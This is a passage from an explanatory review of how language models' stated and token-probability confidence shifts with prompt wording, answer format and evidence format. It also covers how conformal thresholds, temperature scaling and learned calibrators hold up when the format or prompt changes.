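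The effects of model size and the size of the wording change are harder to separate, because the small Qwen models were tested on a switch from numbers to labels and decisions, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were tested on a slight rewording. Nobody seems to have run either test on the other group of models.

Xia and colleagues gave every model the same seven confidence questions, so their results are more useful here. The table converts the robustness scores from the first version of their study into average spreads:

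| Model | Spread when the confidence question changed | Spread when the answer prompt changed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 24.9 points | 4.0 points |
| OLMo 13B | 13.0 | 3.1 |
| OLMo 32B | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Mistral 123B | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 5.5 | 3.8 |

Within each family, larger models were steadier. OLMo 7B's spread was almost as large as that of random numbers, which is about 27 points. Size predicts steadiness less well across families, since Mistral 123B had a larger spread than Qwen2.5 14B.

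A model's confidences under two questions tended to agree more closely when the questions differed only in scale or key word than when one of them asked for a phrase. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had the most trouble with the question that asked for the letter of a phrase.

Both size and wording therefore probably contribute to the gap between the two studies. Even a large model's confidence can shift when the question changes a lot, as GPT-4o's confidence in its answer about the frog shows. A fair test would try both minor and major rewordings on small and large models, repeat one wording unchanged to measure random variation, and report the mean and the rank correlation for each.

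The table also gives a rough idea of which earlier findings a change of wording could undo. Du and colleagues found an average lag of 1.6 points. A study of stated confidence would easily miss an effect that small if it worded the confidence question differently in each language. GPT-4o's over-confidence on Voss's tables was 23 points, about four times its average spread across the seven questions, so the choice of wording probably doesn't account for all of it.

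### The text before a token probability

Researchers can calculate token-probability confidence without asking the model how confident it is, but they still have to choose the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang changed only this text, keeping each model's answers, stated confidence and grades the same. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each on the same four sets of questions.

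In the plainest version, the text was the question followed by "Answer:". In the fullest, it was the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was right. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations:

| Kind of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the plain question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the full prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |
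| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence has a better AUROC than token probability after the plain question, but a worse one than token probability after the full prompt. The better kind of confidence differed between the two versions in eight of the 20 combinations by AUROC and in eight by ECE, counting only cases where the difference was statistically clear in both.

The two prompts have almost the same average ECE for token probability, but this is a coincidence. Mean confidence was 14.9% after the plain question and 73.2% after the full prompt. Confidence was usually too low after the plain question and always too high after the full prompt, so which prompt worked better depended on the model's accuracy. Raising confidence from 15% to 73% reduces the error from 55 points to 3 if a model is right 70% of the time, but increases it from 15 points to 43 if the model is right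 30% of the time. In the experiment, the full prompt gave the lower ECE in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 50% and in none of those below 50%.

The way a model is asked for its confidence could badly distort a comparison of evidence formats. Suppose a new format lowers accuracy from 55% to 35% and leaves token-probability confidence unchanged. If confidence is 15%, the calibration error shrinks from 40 points to 20, so the model looks better calibrated in the new format. If confidence is 73%, the error grows from 18 points to 38, so the model looks worse. The confidence lag, which is the drop in accuracy minus the drop in confidence, is 20 points in both cases, so it is worth reporting alongside expected calibration error (ECE).

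When Kim and Kang moved "Answer:" from the end of the question to the start of the reply, the AUROC lead of stated confidence over token probability changed little, from 0.134 to 0.153. When they added an instruction to give only a short guess, token probability led by 0.019, and with the full prompt it led by 0.055. A researcher who adds a sentence explaining how to read a CSV file might therefore change token-probability confidence even if the table itself has no effect. Including the same sentence in the prose version, or one of similar length and purpose, would help to check this.

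The shift also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker on multiple-choice questions. For four of the five main models, changing the text moved the difference in ECE between the two kinds of confidence by at most 0.057, and the kind with the higher AUROC stayed the same. Even the plainest multiple-choice prompt asked for only a letter, so the prompt versions differed less. Comparisons between languages mostly use multiple-choice questions, so they are less exposed to this problem than tests with free answers.

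### How the answer is written

The spelling of an answer can also change the confidence a model states. Kim and Kang gave models correct answers to questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge question set that lists several accepted forms of each answer. Models stated 11 points more confidence in the dataset's main form than in the first alternative listed, and the gap was 15 points where the two forms were spelled differently. The main form matched the models' own correct answers 77% of the time, compared with 18% for the alternative.

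The content of the answer had only a small effect on the model's confidence. On average, the model was only 6 points more confident in the correct answer than in a plausible wrong answer from another model. In 22% of the pairs, it was more confident in the wrong answer.

Requiring answers in an unusual format could also lower a model's stated confidence, even when it is sure of the answer's value. Reddy and colleagues had models do sums in foreign digits and reply in the same digits. If the test also asked for confidence, a model might report low confidence in "२२" because it would normally write "22", even if it had read the sum correctly and was sure of the total. A version of the test that let the model answer in ordinary digits would separate its confidence in reading the numbers from the effect of writing them.

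## Thresholds and corrections carried over to a new format

Du and colleagues found that acceptance thresholds set in English let through twice the intended share of errors when applied to Tamil. A company that sets a threshold on prose records and then receives CSV files runs a similar risk. Some methods set thresholds with a mathematical guarantee, and others correct the model's confidence. Both use questions with known answers, so their reliability depends on how closely new questions resemble those.

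### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Suppose the company wants at most 10% of the answers it uses to be wrong. It could test the model on questions with known answers and choose the lowest threshold at which no more than 10% of the accepted answers were wrong. But if 10 of 100 accepted answers were wrong, the true error rate could easily be 12% or 14%, so the company needs a safety margin.

Conformal risk control provides one. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, use this version:

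1. List 100 candidate thresholds.
2. For each one, count the known answers it would accept and the errors among them.
3. From these counts, calculate an upper bound that has at least a 95% chance of being above the true error rate.
4. Choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound at or below 10%.

With 100 accepted answers, four errors give a bound of 8.9%, which passes, and five give 10.2%, which fails. Even with no errors, the bound stays above 10% until there are 29 accepted answers.

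This method guarantees, with high probability, that the true error rate among accepted answers will be below the limit. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidence, because poor confidence only reduces the number of answers that pass. Strictly speaking, conformal risk control limits the average loss, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains, but researchers also use the name for methods that use an upper bound, like this one.

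The guarantee requires the new questions to be exchangeable with the known ones, as if someone had shuffled them all together and split them at random. If the known questions are all in prose and the new ones are all in CSV, they are not exchangeable. The error rate may still stay below 10%, but the guarantee no longer applies.

The guarantee did not always hold even when the prompt stayed the same. For one model, Qwen3-4B, errors exceeded the limit in 11% of 500 random splits of the data, more than the intended 5%. Chance variation in the test questions explains some of the excess. Another likely reason is that step 4 picks the best of 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tested. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, avoids this problem by testing thresholds in order from the strictest and stopping at the first failure.

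### A threshold moved to another prompt

Salem and colleagues tested three small models on ARC-Challenge, using half of the 1,172 questions to set the threshold and the other half to test it. They used token-probability confidence, rescaled over the options. They set a threshold with a standard prompt and applied it to two others, one in formal academic language and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Then they reset the threshold for each prompt:

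| Model and prompt | Errors, old threshold | Answered, old threshold | Errors, reset threshold | Answered, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 7.3% | 86.9% | | |
| Qwen3-4B, formal | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard | 7.7% | 72.9% | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B, formal | 9.9% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 4.3% | 52.5% | 7.5% | 64.0% |
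| Gemma 3 4B, standard | 7.3% | 52.1% | | |
| Gemma 3 4B, formal | 6.2% | 50.4% | 7.3% | 59.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, reasoning | 4.8% | 35.4% | 7.1% | 46.0% |

(Errors are a share of the answered questions.)

The formal prompt made little difference to Qwen, but with the reasoning prompt its error rate was twice the limit. Out of 1,000 questions, the old threshold would accept 674 answers, 137 of them wrong. The reset threshold would accept 360, 24 of them wrong, so it removes 113 errors but also 201 right answers. Most of those right answers are lost because Qwen's confidence ranks answers poorly. If it had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, a threshold could have reached the same error rate while accepting at least 575 answers.

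Salem and colleagues say the failure occurred because the reasoning prompt spread the model's probability more widely over the options. That could explain why fewer answers passed the threshold, but not why more of those that passed were wrong. One possible explanation for the errors is that the researchers read the probabilities before the model wrote its reasoning, as Karmakar and Chatterjee did. The confidence would then not apply to the final answer.

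For Llama and Gemma, however, the reasoning prompt lowered the error rate, so the old threshold was stricter than necessary, and resetting it let them answer more questions. The share of accepted answers fell by about 20 points for both Qwen and Llama, but the error rate nearly tripled for Qwen and fell by almost half for Llama. Detecting this difference requires testing the models on questions with known answers.

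The experiment changed the instructions and, in one case, how the model reasoned. It shows that a guarantee can fail when the prompt changes, but it doesn't measure the effect of presenting the same evidence in another format.

### Limits of resetting

If a model makes too many errors, every method has to leave some questions unanswered. Kotte gives the minimum:

minimum share unanswered = (error rate − limit) / (1 − limit)

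If at most 10% of the answers given may be wrong, a model that is right 80% of the time must leave at least 11% of questions unanswered. If an unfamiliar format lowers its accuracy to 70%, the minimum rises to 22%. Out of 1,000 questions with 300 wrong answers, withholding 222 of the wrong answers leaves 78 errors among 778 answers, which is 10%. A real model will also withhold some right answers, so it must leave more questions unanswered than the minimum.

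Another weakness of setting a single threshold on a mixture of formats is that the error limit applies only to the average across that mixture. Salem and colleagues showed this with difficulty instead of format. They set a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half were hard. Qwen's errors exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, compared with none when each difficulty level had its own threshold. A company could have the same problem if CSV files became a larger share of its data.

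Thresholds have also failed when researchers moved them between datasets, with 14 of 16 breaking the limit in Kotte's tests. By contrast, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports that thresholds set on one collection of long factual answers stayed broadly near their targets on another. The questions differed between datasets in both cases, so question difficulty may explain the results better than format does.

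An application can also adjust its threshold as it runs, but only if it receives the right answer after each decision. Kotte found that these updates cut violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually. They still failed on the same 14 of 16 moves between datasets, where the change was abrupt, as a switch to a new file format usually is.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, added a rule that gives more weight to past prompts similar to the current one, but found no consistent gain over simpler updating. Their guarantee covers the long-run average of a violation rate. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.01, it allows that average to be up to 9 percentage points from the target after 1,000 questions.

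### Temperature and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling correct the confidence instead of the threshold. Temperature scaling, which Du and colleagues used across languages, adjusts the probabilities with a single number, T. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes this use of temperature from the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

Platt scaling, in the basic form without Voss's table features, fits two numbers, a and b:

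corrected confidence = σ(a · c + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose a model chooses between two options. When the evidence is in prose, its answers are right 85% of the time at 95% confidence and 55% of the time at 75% confidence. Platt scaling can match both figures with a = 7.67 and b = −5.55. The last column adds invented results for the same questions in CSV:

| Original confidence | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Platt scaling | Accuracy in prose | Accuracy in CSV |
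|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 85% | 85% | 70% |
| 75% | 63% | 55% | 55% | 45% |

In CSV, the correction still turns 95% into 85%, although only 70% of those answers are right.

Both curves always rise, so neither method changes the ranking here, and AUROC stays the same. A threshold of 95% before Platt scaling accepts the same answers as a threshold of 85% after it. The correction makes the number easier to interpret, but it can't help an application choose better answers.

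With more than two options, however, temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence. At T = 2, a top option at 64% with three others at 12% each drops to 43%. A top option at 60% with one other option at 40% drops only to 55%, so it now ranks higher.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) recommends fitting the temperature T separately for each dataset on a small set of known questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a trained network to choose T for each task. Such a network might learn to choose a higher T for CSV, but probably only if its training questions included CSV.

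### Whether learned corrections travel

A trained model can use more information than a curve with one or two parameters. In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) trained small models to judge the answers of 12 larger ones. Given a question and an answer, each small model estimated the chance that the answer was right. In a version called Calib-n, the small model received the answers of five or seven language models together, so it could use disagreement among them as a sign of possible error.

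The researchers used four prompt styles on four sets of factual questions. The table shows ECE for Gemma 2 27B on one of the sets, Natural Questions:

| Prompt | Token probability | Token probability after Platt scaling | Calib-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and its probability | 0.445 | 0.282 | 0.069 |
| Guess only | 0.447 | 0.276 | 0.056 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.395 | 0.226 | 0.095 |
| Six solved examples | 0.235 | 0.133 | 0.088 |

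Calib-n was much better calibrated under every prompt, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage because Platt scaling was apparently fitted poorly. The Brier scores after Platt scaling were between 0.264 and 0.293. Setting its parameters a and b to zero would have given every answer 50% confidence and a better Brier score of 0.25.

Xia and colleagues seem to have trained and tested each confidence model on the same prompt style, so their results show that the method works with several prompts, but not that a confidence model trained on one prompt style still works on another. They note that they didn't test smaller variations in the prompt.

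They did not test unfamiliar evidence formats either, since the questions came without evidence. If a language model misread a CSV file and answered "2", a confidence model given only the question and that answer would have no sign of the misreading. Calib-n might detect the error if other language models gave different answers.

Wang and colleagues, who compared confidence on Math500 and MinervaMath, trained the language model itself to state its confidence more accurately. Their method, CalibSFT, starts by collecting 50 answers from Qwen3-8B to each mathematics training question. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the share of the 50 answers that were right and that answer's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%.

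The training examples covered the whole range of targets equally. Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers and penalised the squared difference between confidence and outcome. They tested four ways of expressing confidence, with and without the CalibSFT stage:

| How the model states confidence | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
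|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in steps of 0.01 | 0.141 → 0.086 | 0.328 → 0.182 | 0.687 → 0.713 |
| Probability in steps of 0.05 | 0.141 → 0.121 | 0.328 → 0.193 | 0.687 → 0.712 |
| Whole number from 0 to 9 | 0.147 → 0.141 | 0.263 → 0.167 | 0.670 → 0.694 |
| Low, medium or high | 0.177 → 0.159 | 0.241 → 0.203 | 0.642 → 0.677 |

CalibSFT helped in every case, including on subjects outside the training data, though calibration stayed worse there than in mathematics. But Wang and colleagues tested each model only on the way of stating confidence it had learned, so a model trained to give probabilities might not be calibrated when asked for a label. They also didn't test whether calibration carries over when the same evidence is rewritten in another format.

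The researchers also measured how many questions the models could answer under an error limit. With a 20% limit on the other subjects, no threshold passed for any of five reinforcement-learning methods. Adding CalibSFT let the models answer 17% to 23% of the questions, while perfect ranking would have let them answer 54.5%. The thresholds were set on questions from the same collections as the test, so the guarantee's main condition held.

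*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing a change in evidence format, but it tests random sampling, not confidence in answers. Models learned to draw random numbers that follow a distribution given in the prompt, and the improvement remained when the researchers rewrote the distribution's parameters as JSON. This kind of training can therefore carry over to a new format.

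### Practical options

A company that receives files in an unfamiliar format has four main options:

| Option | What it needs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Convert files to a familiar format | A program that can read the new format exactly | Ambiguous values, and mistakes the model also makes in the familiar format |
| Recalibrate for the new format | Known answers in that format, for each model | Poor ranking, which means fewer answers pass |
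| Ask in several formats | A conversion program and several requests per question | Mistakes the model makes in every format |
| Send unfamiliar formats to a person | Staff, and a rule for recognising these formats | Files that look familiar but follow another convention |

Exact conversion is usually the best choice because it can make the existing threshold valid again. The results for Qwen illustrate the possible benefit. If the standard and reasoning prompts had been two file formats, converting 1,000 questions to the standard format would have produced 869 answers with 63 errors, whereas resetting the threshold produced only 360 answers with 24 errors.

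A program can also replace foreign digits exactly, whereas giving the model a list of matching digits closed only part of the gap.

Conversion can hide ambiguity, however. If a program turns 03/04/2025 into "3 April 2025" by guessing, nothing in the model's input shows that the date was ambiguous. The program should mark such values as uncertain. Using a language model to convert the file carries a similar risk, because its mistakes will look like ordinary evidence in the next step.

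Recalibration takes more known answers than a quick check would provide. Salem and colleagues moved Llama from MMLU-Pro to ARC-Challenge and set a new threshold there. With 25 known answers, no threshold passed. With 50, the model could answer 28% of questions on average, compared with 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. A company can create test questions cheaply by converting old ones to the new format, but it should also include some real files in that format.

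Asking the same question in several formats, as in Voss's Multi-Format Agreement, can reveal misreadings without any known answers. This need not take more requests than repeated sampling. *Mapping from Meaning* compares the two approaches using six requests for each, asking either six wordings once each or one wording six times. But the company still needs known answers to decide how much agreement is enough, because about one in five of Llama's unanimous answers in Voss's test were wrong.

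Sending files to a person is the safest option when the company has neither a reliable converter nor enough known answers. A simple rule is to send any file with separators, column names or date styles that the company hasn't tested. If the company has tested only European dates, this rule would miss an American file in which every day is 12 or lower. A person could misread those dates too, but could ask the sender what they mean.
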